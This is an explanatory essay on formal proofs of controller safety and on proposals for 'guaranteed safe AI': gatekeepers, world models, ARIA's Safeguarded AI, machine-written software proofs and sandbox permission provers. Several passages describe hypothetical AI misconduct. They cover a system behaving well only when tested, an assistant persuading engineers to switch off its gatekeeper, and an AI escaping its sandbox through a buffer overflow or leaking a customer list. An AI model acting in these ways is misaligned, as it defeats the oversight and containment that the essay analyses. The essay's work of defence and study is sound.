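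Wear changes the machine after the proof is complete. Suppose a car is closing in on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed, so an envelope based on that braking rate lets it come within 10 metres before braking. If worn brakes manage only 4, the car hits the one ahead while still closing at 4.5 metres per second. Computers also fail. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) points out that stray particles cause a steady stream of memory errors, and that proofs of correctness concern idealised descriptions "rather than the physical objects themselves". An engineer can put a lower braking rate into the proof from the start, but the guarantee then depends partly on replacing the brakes before they fall below that rate.

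People are harder to model than brakes. The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS calculates its advisories on the assumption that pilots begin to follow them after five seconds. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and follow its advisories, and by about 8 if only one has it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues list the system's poor handling of behaviour outside its assumptions as one factor in the accident. TCAS had no proof of the kind discussed here, but a proof based on the same assumption would not have covered that flight.

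Under current procedures, pilots must give the advisory priority over the air traffic controller's instructions. This makes the assumption more realistic without any change to the software. ACAS X also models the pilot's delay as random instead of fixed. That helps with slow responses, but it still does not represent a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises.

Flight tests can find such gaps. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters and later tried the system across the United States for nine months. The tests led to changes in the alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

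### The wrong requirement

A system can meet its specification and still not prevent an accident that the specification doesn't cover. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that the collision avoidance system TCAS "performed as intended" in that accident, and they cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

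A specification can also contain mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined software that already had machine-checked proofs and found several non-trivial bugs in the specifications, some of them years old. To save time, the verifier had replaced certain functions with short stand-ins that were supposed to behave the same way, but one stand-in was wrong and hid an error in the specification. In other cases, a condition the proof was supposed to establish came after a point the program could never reach, so the verifier had nothing to refute and the check passed.

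A theorem about a controller can be empty in the same way. If no state satisfies the conditions on the starting set, every controller meets the specification. Conditions that are too weak have a similar effect. For example, a parked vehicle can meet the conditions printed in Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian. *Verifying Verified Code* found some of the bugs it reports by searching automatically for unreachable conditions. Another easy test is to check whether the verifier rejects an obviously failing controller under the same specification.

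Language models have made this problem more common, because they can now write the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a company that sells formal verification, describes a language model that had to formalise an incorrect piece of algebra. The text said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's formal statement required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was impossible and the statement could be proved despite its false conclusion. In another study the article cites, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements passed the software's basic checks, but only 60.5 per cent expressed what the original text meant. The certificate search of Cao and colleagues avoids this risk by not letting the language model alter the statement it has to prove.

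### Faults in and around verified software

Studies of verified programs suggest that proofs are effective against bugs in the code they cover. CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, has a machine-checked proof that the translation is correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed the bugs that users and researchers had found in the compiler. None was in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified last stage, which writes out the machine instructions, and others were in the specification.

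*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how an AI agent ran 105 million automated tests in 2026 on lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof in Lean. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found that a malformed file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. A learned controller's certificate likewise does not cover the operating system the controller runs on or the drivers for its sensors and motors.

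The proof checker can be faulty too. In July 2026, somebody published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, is false. A security notice on Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. Within three days, a researcher had traced the result to a kernel bug and the developers had released a fix (Lean release notes, 2026). Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which a researcher had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

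Exploiting either bug required code written for that purpose. According to the review of CompCert, people are unlikely to run into a checker bug by accident without noticing. An untrusted program that searches for certificates could still exploit one. A second checker helps, but the Collatz case shows that two checkers can fail on the same proof.

### Assumptions to look for

A careful claim includes its limits. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system for verifying software libraries whose guarantee covers only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and the calls that a particular test program makes. The paper also names the processor and operating system models on which the result depends. *Igloo* (2020) presents a method for verifying networked programs, lists its assumptions, and adds that some of them, such as those about what an attacker can do, "cannot be eliminated through formal proofs". The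 table lists such limits for controllers.

| Assumption | What to look for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The proof covers the closed loop | Equations of motion in the theorem, as well as the network's inputs and outputs | The ACAS Xu networks steered aircraft into near collisions |
| The machine stays in the stated range | Starting states, speeds and the behaviour of others | Bak and Tran's proof held above 1,000 feet per second but not just below |
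| The time covered is long enough | A time limit, and what happens between steps | Two aircraft can cross the danger zone between checks one second apart |
| The disturbances match the model | A distribution or a limit, independence between steps, and a confidence level if the model comes from data | The vehicle on a line fails more often than certified if the disturbance is stronger |
| The machine computes what the proof assumes | Number format, order of operations and a margin for rounding | All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested gave wrong bounds for some running networks |
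| The sensors report the true state | A model of sensor faults, tested on the real device | Verified racing cars crashed because of wrong distance readings |
| Actions are timely and exact | Limits on delay and on errors in braking or steering | A cruise-control proof relied on exact maximum braking |
| The hardware stays in condition | Reduced performance in the model, and a maintenance rule | Worn brakes make a permitted distance too short |
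| People behave as modelled | What operators and bystanders may do | Pilots over Überlingen followed a conflicting instruction |
| The specification expresses the intent | A plain-language version, and a test on a controller that should fail | Proofs passed because the program never reached the condition to be checked |
| The checker and supporting software are sound | Which programs the result relies on, and whether a second checker agrees | Two checkers accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture |

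## The argument for extending guarantees to advanced AI

A verified racing car with a few state variables and one requirement, to keep away from the walls, still crashed when shiny surfaces distorted its scanner's readings. Some AI researchers nevertheless want developers to supply guarantees of the same form for the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the fullest version of the proposal. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

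### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not, in a form other people can check.

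Each component has a counterpart in control. For a pendulum, the world model is the dynamics f together with the disturbance distribution d, the specification is reach-avoid with probability p, and the verifier checks the certificate. The AI system takes the place of the controller π. Dalrymple and colleagues add two demands that do not arise for a pendulum. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and the specification should express limits on risk that a society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation.

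The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows where a reach-avoid certificate for a pendulum would fall under the paper's definitions.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | 3 |
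| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 3 |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound with a proof that people can read | 9 |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one component cannot make up for a low level in another. If the world model is a black-box simulator (level 1), even a perfect verifier only establishes facts about the simulator.

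Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade if built in the 1870s. Better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison supports careful modelling more than proof, since bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins.

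The AI can remain a black box. In the usual design, it proposes an action, and a *gatekeeper* allows the action only if there is a proof that it satisfies the specification. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) analyzes a simple version, in which the controller applies a proposed action only if it passes an exact check, and otherwise substitutes a repair that has passed the same check. The paper proves that every applied action is acceptable, however bad the proposals are, assuming that an acceptable repair always exists.

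### "The only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work). In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that safeguards against a superintelligent adversary must make harm impossible under the laws of physics. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), Omohundro adds that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness.

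The claim is hard to dispute if it means that only a guarantee can make control certain. But a guarantee may not be attainable, and AI without one might still stay under control. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish between AGI that turns out to be safe and AGI that people have extremely high confidence is safe. The disagreement is therefore about what could justify such confidence. Tegmark compares AGI to drugs, which companies may not sell without figures for side effects, and proposes to outlaw AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds. Drug companies get those figures from clinical trials, so his comparison supports statistical bounds as much as proofs.

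### Four premises

The practical case for guaranteed safe AI has four premises:

1. People can specify the harms they want to prevent.
2. They can model the relevant part of the world well enough.
3. Software can find the necessary proofs at scale.
4. Developers can restrict deployment to what they have proved.

If all four hold for a particular harm, developers can deploy an AI system with a trustworthy bound on the probability of that harm. The argument can hold for a power grid even if it fails for a chatbot.

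### Specifying harm

For a pendulum, the unsafe set is a range of angles. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone could define such a set for misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and a developer cannot know whether a reader will post a chatbot's answer online or use it in a political speech. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people dispute its edge cases. They also warn that a substitute that is easier to measure may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that formal safety criteria for whole societies may first need progress in other fields, such as models of human thinking.

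Ammann, one of the paper's authors, replies that a specification can mark certain states as off limits in one context, as reach-avoid specifications do, without formalising human preferences as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

Narrow specifications leave part of the problem to people. In Omohundro's version of the DNA example, the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. A proof can show that the machine makes nothing else, but the board still has to decide which sequences are harmless.

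Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise what a system should do. That does not make the task any easier, and a mistake in the formalisation is especially a problem for a method whose whole purpose is to provide a guarantee.

So the premise holds for harms with a definite physical or digital form. Ammann herself does not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves properties of the software around an AI agent, likewise excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation. Its method checks the agent's actions but not the meaning of what the agent writes.

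### Modelling the world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harm happens in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

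Biology is even harder to simulate. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a whole body for years. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

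Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a developer with a world model still has the problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer must now show that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend the time studying the threats directly.

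Ammann replies that a model has to be correct but need not be exact. For example, a model in which a temperature always stays below 50 can be correct without predicting the temperature. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that cannot. To determine whether a virus could infect people, she suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus enter a cell, it cannot infect anyone, and this can be shown without simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

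Ammann's suggestion is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, although she says the larger screening system she builds on it is too hard for current technology. Her suggestion also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to insert a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA, and a test for cell entry would not detect that danger.

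People are the hardest part of the world to overapproximate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, almost any message could lead to harm, so the gatekeeper would have to block it. Using a smaller set means someone has to justify excluding the other behaviours.

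Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. That dismissal is too sweeping, since the control envelopes for robots and cars rely on them. But when another commenter asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, the only concrete answer was to limit how many bits of information people receive from the AI, and the person who suggested this admitted that nobody knows a safe limit.

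Dalrymple and colleagues offer three further defences. One is that the guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound falls with every step, as in the sampled method of Wu and colleagues, and somebody still has to establish ε.

Proponents also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model that is good enough for an attacker to carry out one plan may not be good enough for a gatekeeper, which needs to bound the effects of every action it permits.

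Finally, they reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine the assumptions, but they may still be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verifiable world models among its research directions and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

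Ammann considers the approach best suited to areas that scientists understand well, that are not chaotic, and where individual choices average out. Her examples are electrical grids and supply chains. The modelling premise is plausible for these, but much less so for conversation or politics.

### Finding the proofs

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. They want proofs about what the AI proposes to do, which do not require analysing its parameters. As with certificates, an untrusted AI can search for these proofs, and Tegmark notes that a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

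The evidence for this premise has improved the most. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems successfully wrote programs together with proofs in 82 per cent of attempts in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These results and the certificates that Cao and colleagues obtained from language models weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert labour.

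Better provers do not help with a wrong model or specification. If the specification omits a harm, a better prover may find a proof faster, but the proof will not rule out that harm. If the model is so cautious that the system is unsafe in it, no safety proof exists.

AI might also help to write the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft them and suggest counterexamples, while people audit the results. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but expects major help with modelling only from superintelligent AI. Human experts have spent millions of hours on such models, and he doubts that adding many more experts of the same ability would complete them soon. Progress since 2024 makes his forecast look too pessimistic for work that consists of writing and checking formulas. It is more persuasive for biology, where researchers also need measurements. Auditing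 could also slow the work, because AI-written specifications can pass a program's basic checks and still not express what people meant.

Another option is to translate what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. Tegmark and a colleague trained a small network to add binary numbers, used software to extract its method as a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. *The Singapore Consensus* points out that such translation has a limit, just as a physicist can usually write down a method for steering a rocket but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

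### Restricting deployment

Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers who accept the restriction may fall behind those who do not. He also considers restricting AI to a tool that answers questions unstable, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a short loop that gets the next action from it and carries it out.

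Omohundro's answer is to put gatekeepers on the infrastructure an agent would need, such as DNA synthesisers. A synthesiser that makes only approved sequences restricts every agent equally, whoever built it. This works only if every dangerous route has a gatekeeper. Omohundro acknowledges that regulating large data centres may not be enough, because small models that run on phones may become powerful enough to cause harm. The premise therefore depends on laws and their enforcement as well as engineering.

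Dickson predicts that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough with a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, because the verifier then only has to show that, a step or two from now, the backup could still bring the system to safety. A vehicle or a power grid often has a safe state to return to, but nobody can recall a published password or a released pathogen.

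An AI could also hide something harmful in a correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would work for finding the prime factors of a number, but most programming tasks have countless correct solutions. For such tasks, she suggests a looser rule that limits how much information the choice of solution can carry. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain possible under such rules, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

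Dickson also argues that the owner of a physical machine, such as a DNA synthesiser, may have a valid proof but no way to know whether it matches that machine's actual wiring or whether the machine has a hidden back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which can link a proof to a device. People then have to trust the hardware, however, and Dickson expects they would have to keep inspecting it.

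### What computability rules out

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run, where a safe program is one that never performs a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper can eventually confirm any violation by running the program until the action occurs, but no sound method can certify every safe program.

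A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying that it is safe means proving the conjecture.

The general proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Given any program M, one can build a new program that runs M in isolation and then performs the forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. A method that certified every safe program would therefore identify every M that never stops. Running M identifies every M that does stop, so combining the two methods would solve the halting problem.

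With a time limit, a computer can always answer the question, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the permitted time. But a checker that is right about every program cannot be much faster than that. If it were, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Despite these results, a gatekeeper can still admit only programs that come with a proof. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work if some checkable set contains every program it has to admit and no forbidden one. Developers can design their programs to fall within such a set, though the gatekeeper will reject some safe programs that fall outside it.

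Difficult cases are rare among random programs. In a simulation of 2.2 million short ones, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program that the software could identify. However, an adversary can construct a difficult case on purpose, and a gatekeeper for advanced AI has to be designed with adversaries in mind.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a similar limit and suggests verifying individual outputs instead of trying to characterise all acceptable behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can maximise both generality and certifiable safety. The gatekeeper design is compatible with both conclusions, because it checks proposals one at a time and gives up some generality by rejecting any that lack a proof.

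### NIST's theorem about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests, can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The proof, by a NIST scientist, establishes much less than NIST claimed. An earlier version appeared as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

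Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. If the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement is therefore true for infinitely many of them.

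Suppose a sound checker could verify a proof of such a statement for a very large n. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a valid proof, and output the corresponding prompt x. The program would need a fixed number of bits for the search and about log₂ n more to write down n, which is far fewer than n bits. A short program would therefore output x, contradicting the verified proof that no short program does. So for large n, the checker cannot confirm any statement of this form, even though infinitely many are true.

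The checker cannot prove a fact about how far a prompt can be compressed. This is separate from whether the prompt is harmful, so the theorem does not imply that any harmful prompt gets past the guardrails. For example, a filter that accepts only ten approved questions meets the theorem's conditions and lets no harmful prompt through. Vassilev's argument even assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts.

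Vassilev also gives a version for systems that limit the length of prompts. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones exists in principle, but in practice it would be too long for anyone to write down.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails frequently, and planning for quick recovery. The best reason to follow this advice is that attacks often succeed. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents worked almost every time.

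The incompleteness theorem does not affect guarantees for bounded tasks. It shows that some true statements have no proof in a given system, but the safety of a particular controller can still be provable, as it is for the vehicle on a line, where the proof takes a few steps of algebra.

### A pendulum and a general assistant

The practical differences between the two kinds of task are much more important than the limits from logic.

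| | Balancing a pendulum | Constraining a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State space | An angle and a speed, within fixed limits | The conversation, every file and account the assistant can reach, and what people do with its answers |
| Specification | Reach the upright position without leaving the permitted range | Cause no harm, in tasks that nobody foresaw |
| Adversary | None, only random pushes from a known distribution | People who look for inputs that make it fail, and possibly the assistant itself |

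An adversary makes a probabilistic guarantee much less useful. If the pushes on a pendulum are random, a failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable. But a user who finds the one input in a million that makes an AI assistant fail can use it repeatedly. A guarantee against such users has to cover every possible input, which requires the worst-case analysis that engineers often use probabilities to avoid.

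The task becomes more like the pendulum problem if the guarantee covers only one channel. Suppose an assistant manages a power grid, and a gatekeeper checks that each command keeps voltages and currents within limits. The state is that of the grid, and the specification is a list of limits. If the grid model is sound, the guarantee holds for any command, including one from a manipulated or hostile assistant. It does not cover the assistant's advice to the engineers, which might persuade them to switch the gatekeeper off.

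### Containment and alignment

Ammann states that the purpose of guaranteed safe AI is containment, which would let people get useful work from a powerful system without having to trust its aims. The approach does not attempt the ambitious form of alignment, which means giving an AI system aims that match what people intend. The systems she has in mind could help criminals cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might use physical effects that are missing from the world model.

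Guarantees could plausibly reduce some AI risks. A verified program gives attackers, whether people or AIs, fewer flaws to exploit, and a gatekeeper can protect a power grid from bad commands. Guarantees could replace alignment only if they satisfied all four premises for every serious harm, including harm through persuasion, and Ammann does not claim that they can.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. This is a serious problem for the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, because the evidence for feasibility comes from closed domains. It is less damaging to Ammann's position that many narrow applications could together protect a large part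 of society's infrastructure. Even then, an AI system with harmful aims could act through any channel that has no gatekeeper.

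## What has been put into practice around advanced AI

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build gatekeepers for advanced AI. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on proof software and cybersecurity instead. Other organisations have used AI to verify widely used software and built tools that check what AI agents have permission to do. None of this work guarantees how an advanced AI system will behave, but some of it limits what such a system, or someone attacking it, can do.

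### ARIA's change of direction

David Dalrymple, first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", launched the programme. He planned for one group of researchers to build languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, mainly for the control of physical systems, and for another to train specialised AI systems to use those tools. Together they would produce a general procedure in which an AI system proposes a solution, such as a controller for a power grid, and a gatekeeper allows it into service only if it comes with a proof.

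Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes a political aim as well. ARIA hoped that working demonstrations in safety-critical industries would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. (According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it.)

In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA announced that it had dropped the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that for a year every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills he had wanted specialised ones to learn, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for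 this work to the proof tools.

Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Of the four premises behind guaranteed safe AI, ARIA has become more optimistic about the premise that software can find the proofs and less optimistic about the premise that developers will restrict deployment to what they have proved. A gatekeeper around an AI system works only if the developer installs it, whereas a power company can install a verified firewall whatever AI developers decide.

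Such a firewall was Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration. It would protect links between power stations, water systems or radar sites that once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, offered £20 million for work of this kind. Three to six teams are to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, and an independent team is to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for review. Possible targets include proof checkers and the software that runs trained AI models.

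Without AI, such proofs took so long that few organisations attempted them. ARIA notes that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years.

ARIA argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage against attacks that consist purely of sending data to a system. If they specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". ARIA concedes in the same call that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real routes of attack, which is why it pays for the attacking team. The argument does not cover attacks through deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks from hardware. ARIA uses an estimate that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, which would mean that most of the cost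 comes from attacks these proofs would not stop.

The programme originally targeted certified physical control, which is now one of several applications. Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales and control barrier functions, which are related to barrier certificates, among the kinds of evidence the toolkit should handle. She wants it to store each certificate with the model it applies to, and to use the counterexamples from failed attempts in the next search. One of her examples is a certificate for a neural network that controls a power grid.

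She also wants specifications that compare an outcome with what would happen if nothing were done. For example, if a grid has a 2 per cent chance of a blackout this winter without the new controller, such a specification might allow at most a 2.1 per cent chance with it.

This part of the programme could reduce the risk that a learned controller destabilises a grid or a factory. For now it is an ambition, because neural certificates have been fully proved only for systems with up to about five state variables, and a national grid has vastly more. Even with a successful proof, the grid model could be wrong, so Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming measurements with the model.

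### Proofs about the software around AI

The search for proofs has advanced much faster in ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, presents proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

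The proofs grew out of *fuzzing*, a testing method in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library. For 239 of these entry points, Anthropic and Theorem replaced the test with a theorem that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed assertion (a check written into the code by programmers) or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory reserved for some data. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

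The theorems are about the compiled machine instructions, so they hold even if the compiler has a bug. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to trust the theorem statements and the model of the processor and operating system.

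OpenNET reports that the attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. This is a stronger result than a proof of safety, because a program that never crashes can still return the wrong answer.

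The no-crash theorems are also limited to the chosen entry points of each library, and they assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget. They apply to RISC-V processors, but Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and with a different version of the standard C library.

Two other groups soon published proofs for those processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete run of an x86 program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The standard C library makes this much harder than the RISC-V case. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text, for example, has 316 instructions in the version Leip analysed, compared with 14 in the simpler RISC-V library. The theorem assumes one particular processor and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It also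 does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main part begins.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption, as compiled for ARM. The properties they proved go well beyond the absence of crashes and include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A reviewer therefore has 250 times less to read, although 26,000 lines could still contain a mistake. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

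Such proofs can protect AI systems from attackers, and they can also protect other computers from AI systems. Suppose an agent downloads an XML file and opens it with a library like libexpat. A buffer overflow in the library could let whoever wrote the file take control of the agent's computer without persuading the AI of anything. The same kind of flaw could help a misbehaving AI escape from its *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which it runs. A proof that the library has no buffer overflows rules out both kinds of attack through that flaw.

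But the theorems do not cover what the AI decides to do. If an agent uses a flawless library to read a customer list and then emails the list to a stranger, every program involved exits normally. Verifying the software that runs the AI model would not change this, because a proof that the computer calculates the network's output correctly would hold whether the output is good advice or a lie.

### Proofs about what an agent may do

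Permission proofs come closer to an AI system's conduct because they cover its actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs each agent in a sandbox, and a separate program, the supervisor, checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy. The supervisor can let the agent read from an online service but not change anything there. It also withholds the real passwords and keys from the agent, adding them to a request only after it has passed the checks.

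The rules of a policy can interact in ways its author did not foresee. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the software, gives the example of a read-only file system with a writable folder attached inside it. OpenShell's prover translates the policy into logical constraints and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether any combination of values would permit something dangerous. zredlined (2026), the developer who submitted the prover's code, says it checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write where the policy's author intended it only to read.

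A simplified policy shows how the question about writing works. The author wants an agent only to read from the server code.example, and gives it two programs:

- *curl* may send GET requests, which ask for a page. The supervisor inspects this traffic and blocks everything else.
- *git* may connect to the server. The supervisor does not inspect its traffic.

If p is the program and a the action, the policy allows an action when

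(p = curl and a = GET) or p = git.

The solver looks for values of p and a that satisfy this condition while a is a write. It answers "sat" and returns p = git, a = push, because push is the command that uploads changes. The author then restricts git to fetch, a command for downloading. The condition becomes

(p = curl and a = GET) or (p = git and a = fetch).

Neither remaining action counts as a write, so the solver returns "unsat". If the supervisor enforces the policy correctly, the agent cannot perform any action that counts as a write on that server, even if the agent has been manipulated or is trying to do harm. This guarantee does not rely on probabilities or on analysis of the neural network.

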